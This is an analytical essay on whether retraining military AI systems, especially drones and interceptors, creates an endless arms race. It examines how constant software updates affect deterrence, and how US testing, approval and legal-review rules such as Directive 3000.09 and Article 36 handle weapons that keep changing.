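The argument for an endless race is that neither side reaches a strategy it can keep. In many games, learners cycle through strategies without settling on one. In Go, attackers found a way to beat every defence, using much less computing power than it took to build most of the defenders. As long as an enemy can find similar methods, each successful defence only delays the next successful attack. The exchanges in Ukraine are the best evidence that this happens outside games.

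Fear of falling behind adds to the pressure. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if rivals let machines make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, treats this as a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes others less secure. Each side automates more to keep up, and both may end up with less control over a war.

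Scharre compares this with financial markets, where trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by introducing automatic trading halts when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on a similar safeguard themselves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI may advance a long way during negotiations.

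### Pressure to cut testing

Rivals in a hurry may also skip tests. Scharre's clearest example is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition that caused a crash in April 2000 and killed 19 service members. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

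The V-22's deadline came from the budget, however, not from a rival's aircraft. The case shows that a military will cut tests when it is short of time. It is reasonable to infer that foreign competition has the same effect, but Scharre gives no example of this in a fielded AI system. Slow organisations can also be careless. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

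Frequent retraining makes it harder for testing to keep up than it was with older weapons. If a full set of tests takes six weeks and a new version is ready every four weeks, each version arrives before testing of the previous one is finished. The force can shorten the tests, run several sets at once or skip some versions. Checking for forgetting, meaning lost performance against earlier opponents, also takes longer with each enemy update. After two years of monthly updates, a complete check covers 24 opponents.

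Militaries have reasons to resist this pressure, since they want weapons they can trust. Scharre expects the risk to be greatest in wartime, but for cheap drones it seems just as likely to be lower then, because a unit that flies them every day will notice a bad update within days and can go back to the old version. Operators of a missile-defence system that never fires in peacetime have no such chance to notice a bad update.

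### What slows the race

Each round tends to bring less improvement than the one before. The Core War programs changed less with each round, and progress in Simione and Nolfi's simulation appears to have levelled off. An armed force also faces limits that neither experiment had.

One limit is data. Ukrainian developers have more footage than they can label, but footage of failures becomes scarcer as a defence improves. In the raid where Ukraine stopped 108 of 111 non-jet drones, engineers had only three failures to learn from. Computing power rarely limits the training of a small policy, since one desktop computer was enough for Gavin and Bronz's net-carrying drones. But the finished policy has to run on a small chip with little power, and the interceptor's motors limit its speed however good the policy is.

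Factories and purchasing offices are slower still. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of persistent limits on industrial capacity and slow buying of new technology.

These limits count against the claim that capability keeps rising, but they barely weaken the claim that both sides must keep updating. In the bacteria, adaptation continued even as escalation slowed.

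### Do the budgets look like an arms race?

Despite his worries about speed and testing, Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.

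The budgets Richardson studied would qualify or come close. Before adjusting for inflation, they grew by about 10 percent a year on average and by 21 percent in the last year. By contrast, the Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

American plans have since grown much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them in fiscal year 2027, or 5 percent of a $1.5 trillion request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

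That is a 242-fold increase, but the figure greatly overstates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned programmes together for the first time, so some of the money would previously have appeared elsewhere. ExecutiveGov reports that spending across all drone and counter-drone programmes would triple. These figures also include airframes, training and maintenance, and none of them shows what the Pentagon spends on retraining AI systems.

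Congress had not provided most of this money by the autumn. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by simple majority. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* listed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the new group.

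Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if reconciliation fails, the Pentagon may buy fewer expensive traditional weapons to pay for drones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Drone spending would then rise by more than total spending, and Wallace's test measures the total.

The full request was 42 percent larger than the current year's budget, far above Wallace's threshold. But the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* puts $350 billion of it in a separate mandatory request. Without that money, the increase would be roughly 9 percent before inflation, just under the threshold. The Senate committee describes its recommendation as the largest inflation-adjusted annual discretionary investment in defence in American history. It still comes to 3.22 percent of national income, well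 below the Cold War average.

The cause of the growth is also unclear. The Pentagon announced the group's predecessor, Replicator, in 2023 as an explicit answer to China. Defense One (2026) reports that Replicator was struggling without consistent funding by 2025 and that the Pentagon dissolved it late that year, so rivalry with China had not been enough to secure the money. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) linked the new request to drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine, a war between two other countries. The Senate committee also points to years when defence budgets failed to keep up with inflation, which is partly a domestic explanation.

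American figures alone cannot establish that there is an arms race, because Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides. Russia reportedly plans more jet drones, but it is already at war.

Scharre's conclusion that there was no arms race in 2021 therefore still seems right by his definition, though his 0.7 percent figure is out of date as a guide to how much the Pentagon wants to spend. But his definition would exclude a contest in which two forces retrained every week at trivial cost, each forcing the other to respond, because it would not show in their budgets. Scharre accepts that the biologists' broader meaning of "arms race" could fit a contest in speed.

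### Where each claim holds

| Kind of system | Must both sides keep updating? | Does capability keep rising? | Does rivalry keep pushing spending up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and guidance software on small drones | Probably, in wartime | For a time, within the limits of the chip and airframe | No clear sign, since retraining can be cheap |
| Radio links and jammers | Yes, in wartime | Unclear, because old frequencies can become useful again | Unknown |
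| Attack drones and interceptors as complete machines | Yes, over months or years | Yes, so far | Probably in the war in Ukraine; unclear elsewhere |
| Commercial language models used by staff | No evidence of it | Yes, mostly for commercial reasons | No clear sign |

The evidence is strongest that militaries need to keep updating their systems, mainly cheap ones that face the enemy every day. Continued improvement is plausible for months or years at a time, especially after a hardware change starts a new contest. The evidence for runaway spending is weakest, and it concerns building more machines far more than retraining them.

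Nearly all the military evidence comes from a war, where each side learns from its losses when its software has stopped working. Rivals at peace don't get that signal and have to rely on intelligence about what the other side might have built. They could update too little, because nothing appears to be failing, or too much, because each prepares for software the other never built.

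## What constant change does to deterrence

Rivals at peace deter each other through what each expects the other to do, and every update to their AI systems can put those expectations out of date. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s, gave the best-known account of how such expectations work. People often cite him for the view that a threat works only if the other side can foresee the response. He also explained how a threat can work when neither side knows what the response will be.

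### Why a response should be foreseeable

In a zero-sum game, being predictable is a weakness. *Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) explains that a player in such a game chooses at random so that its opponent can't work out its next move or spot its habits, as in the low-or-high drone game.

Deterrence is not zero-sum, because both sides may prefer peace to war. To deter an attack, a defender needs the attacker to anticipate the response correctly, because a response that comes as a complete surprise can defeat or punish an attack but can't discourage it.

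Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that Schelling thought deterrence needs reassurance as well as a clear and credible threat. The attacker must believe it won't be punished if it holds back, since otherwise it gains nothing by restraint.

It can be hard to make a threat credible. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that states sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had recalculated whether fighting was worthwhile, because people expect a country to defend itself. Going to war over Germany's attack on Poland was different, because a government could have decided either way.

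One solution is to make backing out very hard. Schelling's example is the small Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. The garrison's value as a deterrent therefore depended very little on how well it could fight.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

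A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling (1980) offers a way around this in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960). A state that would never deliberately start such a war can still take steps that raise the risk of one starting through accident, panic or loss of control.

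He also pictured two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and both might fall by accident, which gives the other a reason to give way.

A state can also scale down a threat that is too big for the occasion by threatening only a chance of disaster. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, a 1 percent risk of it amounts to an expected harm of 10 units.

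This kind of threat still works only if the attacker recognises that the risk exists and has some idea of its size. The attacker need not know whether its own attack would be the one to set off the disaster.

Retraining mostly creates uncertainty about how the fighting would go, which affects deterrence very differently from Schelling's uncertainty about whether a punishment will follow.

### A worked example

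In an example with invented numbers, an attacker would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 55 by fighting it, whatever the outcome. As both sides retrain, the attacker's chance of winning swings between 0.4 and 0.6. Its expected gain is 100 times that chance, minus 55 and minus any expected punishment.

| | Chance of winning 0.4 | Average (0.5) | Chance of winning 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | −15 | −5 | +5 |
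| 10% chance of a punishment costing 1,000 | −115 | −105 | −95 |
| 0.4% chance of a punishment costing 1,000 | −19 | −9 | +1 |
| 10% chance of a punishment costing 40 | −19 | −9 | +1 |

Without any punishment, an attacker that knows only its average chance of success expects to lose 5, so it doesn't attack. An attacker that knows when its chance is 0.6 expects to gain 5 by attacking then, so it has a reason to attack.

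A 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 to punishment lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 100, whatever the chance of victory. Even certain victory would then leave the attacker 55 worse off, so the swing in the odds no longer matters. Retraining could undo this only by reducing the chance of punishment, which would have to fall below 0.5 percent before attacking at a 0.6 chance of victory became worthwhile again.

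Deterrence has a much smaller margin when the threatened punishment is conventional. If the defender can threaten only drone strikes that inflict a loss of 40, with the same 10 percent chance, the attacker still gains by choosing when to attack. Constant change is therefore a bigger problem for states that rely on denial or modest conventional retaliation to deter attacks.

The attacker does not need to know perfectly when to attack. Suppose good and bad periods are equally common, there is no punishment, and the attacker moves only when its spies report a good period. The attacker gains on average if the reports are right more than 75 percent of the time.

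But the reports have to be right about the day of the attack. If an invasion takes three months to prepare and the balance changes every month in no particular order, a report on today's balance reveals nothing about the one the invasion will meet. The attacker is back to the average and stays at home. If the balance followed a regular cycle, the attacker could schedule its invasion for the next good month. A regular cycle would thus be more dangerous than an irregular one. (The recurrence theorems guarantee only that play returns near its starting point, not when.)

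### Tactics and rules for retaliation

When a military retrains an interceptor to chase drones differently, it changes its tactics. This alters the chance that an attack succeeds, so it mainly affects deterrence by denial. Changing the rules for when and how hard to retaliate alters the likelihood and severity of punishment. A state can therefore keep its tactics secret and changeable while keeping its retaliation rules public and stable.

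Kunertova (2026) gives NATO similar advice in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. The alliance should "deter by ambiguity", hiding its sensitive AI systems so that adversaries cannot explain how they work. It should also clarify its escalation thresholds and decide what would trigger a response, but Kunertova means that the allies should agree on these among themselves. Whether to tell Russia is a separate decision, and by Schelling's reasoning a trigger known only to the allies can't deter anyone else.

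If control of retaliation and the drones' onboard networks run on different systems, people or a short fixed program can control retaliation while the networks retrain every week. For nuclear weapons, human control is largely declared policy. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, quotes an American commitment from 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. He also lists Britain, France and China, but not Russia, among the states that have said they will not bring AI into key nuclear decisions.

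Separating operational planning from escalation advice is much harder if one large model does both. Both tasks use the same weights, so training that improves the planning can also change the advice. Testing the old and new versions on the same crises might not reveal the change, because it might appear only under conditions the test leaves out. In Payne's crisis games, adding a deadline was enough to change how GPT-5.2 behaved.

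### What could leak between them

An unchanged rule can produce different results if something it relies on changes. Suppose a state puts its retaliatory force on alert whenever its warning software rates an attack as more than 95 percent likely. Engineers then retrain the software to recognise a new type of missile. If the old version gave one false alarm above that level every ten years and the new version gives one a year, false alarms will put the force on alert ten times as often.

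Developers would struggle to rule this out through testing. Horowitz points out that there is no large set of recorded nuclear attacks to learn from, so they would have to train warning software on simulated ones. He also recalls a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system did not use machine learning, but the case shows how much can depend on whether an operator trusts its warnings.

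Tactical updates could also threaten the enemy's means of retaliation. Software that gets better at spotting lorries from a drone may also get better at spotting mobile missile launchers, and similar methods might help sensors find submarines. In the worked example, this would lower the 10 percent. A state that feared such a change might strike early or loosen control over its weapons, even if its rival had updated the software for ordinary combat.

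Horowitz doubts that AI would make it easy to destroy mobile launchers or track submarines, because an algorithm solves only part of either problem. An attacker has to find all the launchers at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. At sea, the tracking drones have to stay quiet and run for long periods on little power, with poor communications.

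Faster tactics could also change the rules for nuclear retaliation. If a conventional war could be lost in hours, leaders may fear losing before they can decide anything. They might then adopt a policy of launching on warning, or authorize subordinates to retaliate. Kunertova recommends delegating command authority in advance for situations with very little time, although her advice concerns AI-enabled warfare in general and not nuclear launch.

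Even if none of this has happened, the opponent has to believe that it hasn't. From outside, an update to an interceptor's steering looks the same as an update to the software that recommends targets for retaliation.

### How retraining could weaken deterrence

A force that finds a flaw in its rival's current software has an advantage that the next update may remove. In the worked example, an attacker that has a good month and expects only average ones later has a reason to attack now. If its advantage were lasting, it could wait to see whether it needed to fight.

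The rival can work this out too, and may fear an attack before the update is ready. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could become trapped in a cycle of increasing fear. His example is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Each would rather the other left, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

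Suppose a state loses 10 units if it strikes first, whatever its rival does. If it waits, it loses nothing if the rival also waits, and 40 if the rival strikes. The state should strike if it thinks the chance of being struck is above 25 percent. If secret updates could raise the loss from a surprise attack to 100, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Both sides then need more reassurance to hold back, even though neither has become more hostile.

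Frequent updates also give an attacker more chances to misjudge its opponent. Suppose that after each update the attacker has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly seeing an opening, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a year is then 5 percent with annual updates and 46 percent with monthly ones. Errors about successive versions are probably correlated, which would lower the second figure, but deterrence has to hold after every update, not just on average. An attack based on a mistaken estimate might well fail, as Argentina's did in the Falklands, but it would still be a failure of deterrence.

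Deterrence also requires a force to show what it can do, but a rival that sees a capability can prepare for it and may make it useless in war. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long described this trade-off in a 2020 article in *International Security*. They argued that a state has more reason to reveal a capability if it would be hard for the rival to counter, or if the state has other ways of doing the same job.

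Learning systems seem to make concealment more attractive, because a rival that can retrain quickly can also quickly counter any capability it has seen. In the Go experiments, repairing a program against a known attack took little computing power. Lonergan likewise judges that secrecy makes it especially hard to signal AI capabilities by displaying them.

However, an owner loses less by showing a version that is about to be replaced. But showing the old version does not prove that the new one is better, and it can reveal more than the owner intended, since an attack on one version may also work on related ones, as happened in Go. A force could instead demonstrate how fast it adapts. During an exercise, it could change the targets' behaviour without warning and let foreign observers see how many days its interceptors take to recover their hit rate. The observers would learn something lasting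 about the force without learning how any one version works.

### Doubt as a reason for caution

Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty about AI makes states more careful. States do not know what the next systems will be able to do, what their rivals have built or stolen, or how much of this uncertainty will last. New systems often fail against a determined enemy, and Drexler expects the exchange of measures and countermeasures to make war "a greater gamble" that no state could be confident of winning.

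The worked example supports this only in part, because doubt doesn't protect a defender that is even slightly too weak on average. In the example, the attacker couldn't tell good months from bad, and was deterred because its average expected gain was negative. If its chances of winning were 0.06 higher, at 0.46 in a bad month and 0.66 in a good one, its expected gain would be −9 in a bad month, +11 in a good one and +1 on average. An attacker that could tell the months apart would then attack only in the good ones, but one that couldn't would attack in any month.

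Leaders may also be averse to risk, perhaps because they would lose office after a failed war. Doubt would then deter them even when the odds slightly favoured war. But Drexler warns that a side that believes it is losing the race may take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. In the example, if the attacker would lose 20 by waiting, a war with an expected loss of 5 becomes the better choice. A threatened punishment of 1,000 would still deter it, unless it expected to lose more than 105 by waiting. Drexler therefore sees danger in the uncertainty ending, because one side would then know it was losing.

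Lonergan argues that AI will not have a uniform effect on deterrence, because "military AI" covers many tools and states want to deter many things. Autonomous weapons may make a threat more credible if the defender can show that they work. They can also undermine the promise to spare an opponent that backs down, because the opponent may doubt that anyone can stop them. Fast retaliation has the same two effects. Software that assesses an adversary's intentions more accurately would reduce misunderstandings, provided it is reliable.

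She also suggests that states may find it easier to deter a particular use of AI in one crisis than to discourage its use in general, as has happened with cyberattacks. That seems right for retraining, since a threat might stop a rival from using its drones against a particular city, but no threat is likely to stop it from updating them.

Lonergan does not conclude that the effects are small. A better argument for that view is that people still decide whether to go to war, and nuclear retaliation is still the worst consequence they could face, however often the software changes. Kunertova describes a workshop that considered a massed attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. The participants preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered it politically unacceptable to disable electronics with a nuclear burst. Kunertova concludes that escalation is driven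 by the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, not by the involvement of AI. However, a workshop of Western experts cannot show what Russian leaders would do.

It is also unclear whether retraining changes the chance of winning a war by anywhere near 20 percentage points. Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones rose by about that much, but larger Russian launches offset the gain. An improvement with one weapon can have little effect on the outcome of a war, which also depends on numbers, money and territory.

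### Horowitz's middle position

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks that people who worry about AI's effect on strategic stability and people who don't may both be right at different times. Strategic stability is a balance in which neither side feels pressure to start or escalate a war it does not want. He accepts that there is no evidence yet to settle the question, because armed forces have barely begun to put AI into their nuclear systems.

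Horowitz focuses on the gap between how well a technology works and how well people think it works. Early on, people tend to trust it too much. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews relied on faulty identification. Disappointment can then lead people to trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles when faster-firing ones were ready. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for stability. An overconfident force may hand warning tasks to software, or take chances in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance.

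His model follows a technology over years and does not address monthly version changes. Operators learn how far to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail. If an update changes where the system fails, some of that experience becomes misleading, and the operators may not notice. Frequent retraining could therefore keep a force in the early period for longer, unless each update is small or comes with a clear account of what has changed. In its AI strategy, the Department of War pushes in the risky direction by telling officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", although this instruction is not specific to nuclear weapons.

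Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to risk automation depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to rely on unreliable automation, but one that fears losing its arsenal or its leaders in a first strike may accept the risk. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted, and links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weakness in conventional forces. Autocrats may also prefer automated systems if they distrust their own officers.

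This fits the worked example, in which a secure punishment made the swings in tactics irrelevant. But a state's confidence depends partly on how it judges its rival's sensors and software. If those change every month, a state may stop feeling secure even though its own arsenal has not changed. The argument is therefore strongest for countries with large and varied forces, such as the United States, and weakest for those with a few launchers that a better recognition model might find.

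### Project Grant

Project Grant is one of the seven projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which lists it under intelligence. The Department of War describes its purpose in one line, as a transformation of deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results."

The public record adds almost nothing to that line. The Department of War's press release for the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, repeats it, as did the website of the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the projects. The site named the office's deputy for intelligence, Rob Malpass, but no leader for Project Grant, although under the strategy, each project was to have one accountable leader. The strategy also required monthly progress reports and a first demonstration by early July,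 both for senior officials. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the demonstration took place.

The department has been more open about another of the seven projects. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) covers the public launch in June of a system whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational data and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, has since disclosed less. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its redesigned website lists only two officials and no longer gives basic details of its priorities and structure.

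Any account of what Project Grant does is therefore a guess. "Static postures" could plausibly mean forces stationed in fixed places and backed by standing threats, and "speculation" the guesswork about whether they deter anyone. "Dynamic pressure" would then mean varying deployments, exercises or displays of new weapons while software tracks how the rival reacts. If so, the project would apply the method of retraining to deterrence, by trying something, measuring the response and adjusting.

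A static posture can deter. The Berlin garrison worked by staying where it was and leaving the next move to the other side. Pressure that keeps changing is closer to what Schelling called compellence, which tries to make an opponent change what it is already doing. It can also weaken reassurance, because a rival has less reason to behave well if it will face new pressure regardless.

Interpretable results would be valuable because successful deterrence is hard to observe. When no attack comes, the threat may have worked, or the rival may never have meant to attack. Measuring reactions to smaller events is easier but still slow. Suppose a rival's aircraft approach a border in 30 percent of ordinary weeks and in 20 percent of weeks when the defender applies pressure. An analyst would need about 290 weeks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent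 significance level. Collecting that data would take more than eleven years, during which both sides would change their software many times.

Analysts could get results sooner by measuring more frequent events, such as radar activity or radio traffic. But those signals are less closely tied to the decision to go to war, and the rival can manipulate them. If the rival realised that its reactions determined the level of pressure, it could react strongly to whatever it wanted stopped and hide its reaction to whatever it really feared.

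## Rules and agreements for weapons that keep changing

A state can't reliably tell a rival how its weapons will behave unless it knows this itself. Armed forces find out by testing, and officials approve a weapon based on the results. But those results describe the version tested, and retraining replaces that version.

An engineer who rewrites one function in an ordinary program can trace which other parts use it and check those. A neural network has few separate parts to trace, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) help determine its response to many kinds of input. An update meant to improve recognition of a new drone can therefore also change how the network responds to a helicopter. Engineers can rarely predict such side effects from the weights, so they have to test the new version.

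### Rerunning old situations on a new version

The standard check for side effects is a regression test. Testers keep a fixed set of situations, each with a required result, and rerun all of them on every new version.

Suppose a defender has retrained its interceptor to catch jet-powered drones. Before releasing the update, testers put the old and new versions through the same 1,000 simulated situations. In 200 of them, the only aircraft nearby is a friendly helicopter, and the interceptor passes the test if it leaves the helicopter alone. The numbers are invented.

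| Situation | Cases | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone, clear weather | 300 | 285 | 288 |
| Propeller drone, cloud or rain | 200 | 170 | 172 |
| Jet drone | 300 | 120 | 225 |
| Friendly helicopter | 200 | 199 | 190 |
| All | 1,000 | 774 | 875 |

The overall pass rate rises from 77 to 88 percent, and the interceptor is much better at the task it was retrained for. But it now attacks the helicopter in ten cases instead of one, perhaps because it has to decide sooner to catch a faster drone. Since a tester who looked only at the overall rate would release the update, a careful tester sets a separate error limit for each group of cases, with the strictest limits where a mistake would kill friendly forces or civilians, and blocks any version that exceeds a limit.

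A regression test is less effective at catching rare failures. Suppose the engineers fix the problem and the next version passes all 200 helicopter cases. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1.5 percent here. If the force's interceptors meet friendly helicopters 1,000 times a year, that could still mean 15 attacks a year. Lowering that limit to one attack would require about 3,000 cases without a failure, all resembling real encounters.

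Testing against recorded engagements also can't reveal failures in situations that nobody thought to include. KataGo's developer could have rerun any number of ordinary Go games without finding the ring attack. A recorded enemy doesn't respond to the new version, so the test shows whether the interceptor still handles old behaviour, but little about how the enemy will exploit the update.

The test set can also become less useful over time. Footage of recent failures is the most useful material for both training and testing, but a model that has trained on a case will probably pass it whether or not it has learned anything general. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes a Pentagon testing manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. With monthly retraining, somebody has to divide each month's failures between training and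 testing, and a defence that lets only three drones through provides very few failures to divide. Even a separate test set loses value if engineers keep adjusting a version until it passes.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon issued the original in 2012, and as of March 2026 the latest update was the January 2023 text (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then required the Pentagon to revise the directive by September 3 and review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the revision as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so this section describes the 2023 provisions.

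The directive treats fast retraining as desirable, and requires tests of a weapon that uses AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. If the weapon needs senior approval, its developers must also show, before it enters service, that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The Department of Defense requires "appropriate" testing of changes made after the first round of operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. This amounts to a regression test of the safety features. The clause does not require testers to check whether the new version can still beat an older enemy tactic, although a more general provision requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries".

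The directive ties more demanding tests to what it calls operating states, which for an interceptor might be searching, chasing and returning to base. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised state, and possibly a test of the whole system if it can move between states in new ways. These triggers suit conventional software, where new behaviour often comes with a new state. A retrained interceptor may keep the same states but choose its targets differently. Unless testers count that as a revised state, this part of the directive doesn't require them to go beyond the safety check.

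The director's office may also be less able to insist. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### When an update needs new approval

Weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if it differs so much from the approved one that it falls outside what the officials agreed to. Those differences can be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures expected from the enemy. A minor software update might therefore need a new review if the expected countermeasures have changed.

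The Department of Defense does not say how large a difference is substantial, but its directive makes the approved version the point of comparison. This matters for a weapon that changes every month, because twelve updates could each be minor compared with the one before and still add up to a different weapon. Under the directive's wording, the twelfth update should then go back for review, provided someone has kept comparing the updates with the approved version.

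Many of the drones in this kind of contest would not need senior approval. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, including first-person-view drones that steer themselves over the last stretch. It also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at objects such as drones and missiles. An interceptor guarding an air base would usually qualify, so its owner could field each update without asking the three officials, but would still have to test it. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for other weapons, but the waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing.

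The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon, so it may not apply to a commercial language model that drafts strike plans, even though such models change often. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Updates to that software would then be subject to the same testing rules as updates to a drone.

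### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that a weapon modified after passing a review needs another. On a strict reading, this requires a legal review every time an AI system is retrained.

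The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The directive sets no minimum size for a modification that requires review.

Since lawyers could hardly repeat a full review every month, they could approve a range of behaviour, such as the permitted types of target, the area of use and the highest acceptable rate of attacks on protected objects. Each new version would have to pass tests confirming that it stays within that range, and lawyers would review only the versions that failed. This is workable for a system that stays fixed between updates, but one that learned during a mission could leave the approved range before anyone had tested the change.

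Article 36 does little to reassure rivals, because it does not require states to publish their weapons reviews. Two enemies could both comply fully and still learn nothing about each other's weapons.

### Testing and the 30-day aim

The Pentagon's aim of deploying commercial models within 30 days of release leaves little time for any of this. Courtney, a US Navy officer, finds that approval to run new software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. If a developer released a model every month, January's model would be approved in April at the earliest, when at least two newer ones would already be available.

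The January strategy addresses this with a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have arisen, and proposes a standing system of certification tiers. At present, one service's tests carry no formal weight with another, so a model may need full retesting each time it moves between services. If the services accepted each other's results, they would save time without dropping any tests. Courtney also wants operational testing to routinely include attacks on the model, which would cover some of what a regression test leaves out.

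Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would settle this by writing the review process and testing criteria into law. It would also create a record of failures and near misses. Liang reports that the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate's text would get through Congress.

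In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned against revising the directive in a way that compresses testing. One risk he raised is that an adversary able to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon might deliberately make it kill friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country withdraws American basing rights. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness.

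The White House memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires testing and says no company may be able to materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from replacing a model without warning.

### What rivals could tell each other

None of these rules obliges a state to tell its rival anything. Confidence-building measures are meant to encourage states to share information. *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington research institute CNAS, defines them as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended war, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. According to CNAS, military strength could become harder to judge as more of it moves into software, or easier if states use AI to collect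 and analyse intelligence.

One proposal is for states to develop standards for notifying each other about AI-enabled systems, which could be extended to major updates. A 1988 agreement set a precedent by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile launches. Each side could detect the other's launches by satellite, so it would know if the other had failed to give warning. Satellites cannot detect software updates. A rival that received notice of an update could perhaps confirm that the weapon now behaved differently, but it could not tell whether the notice was complete or whether other updates had gone unannounced.

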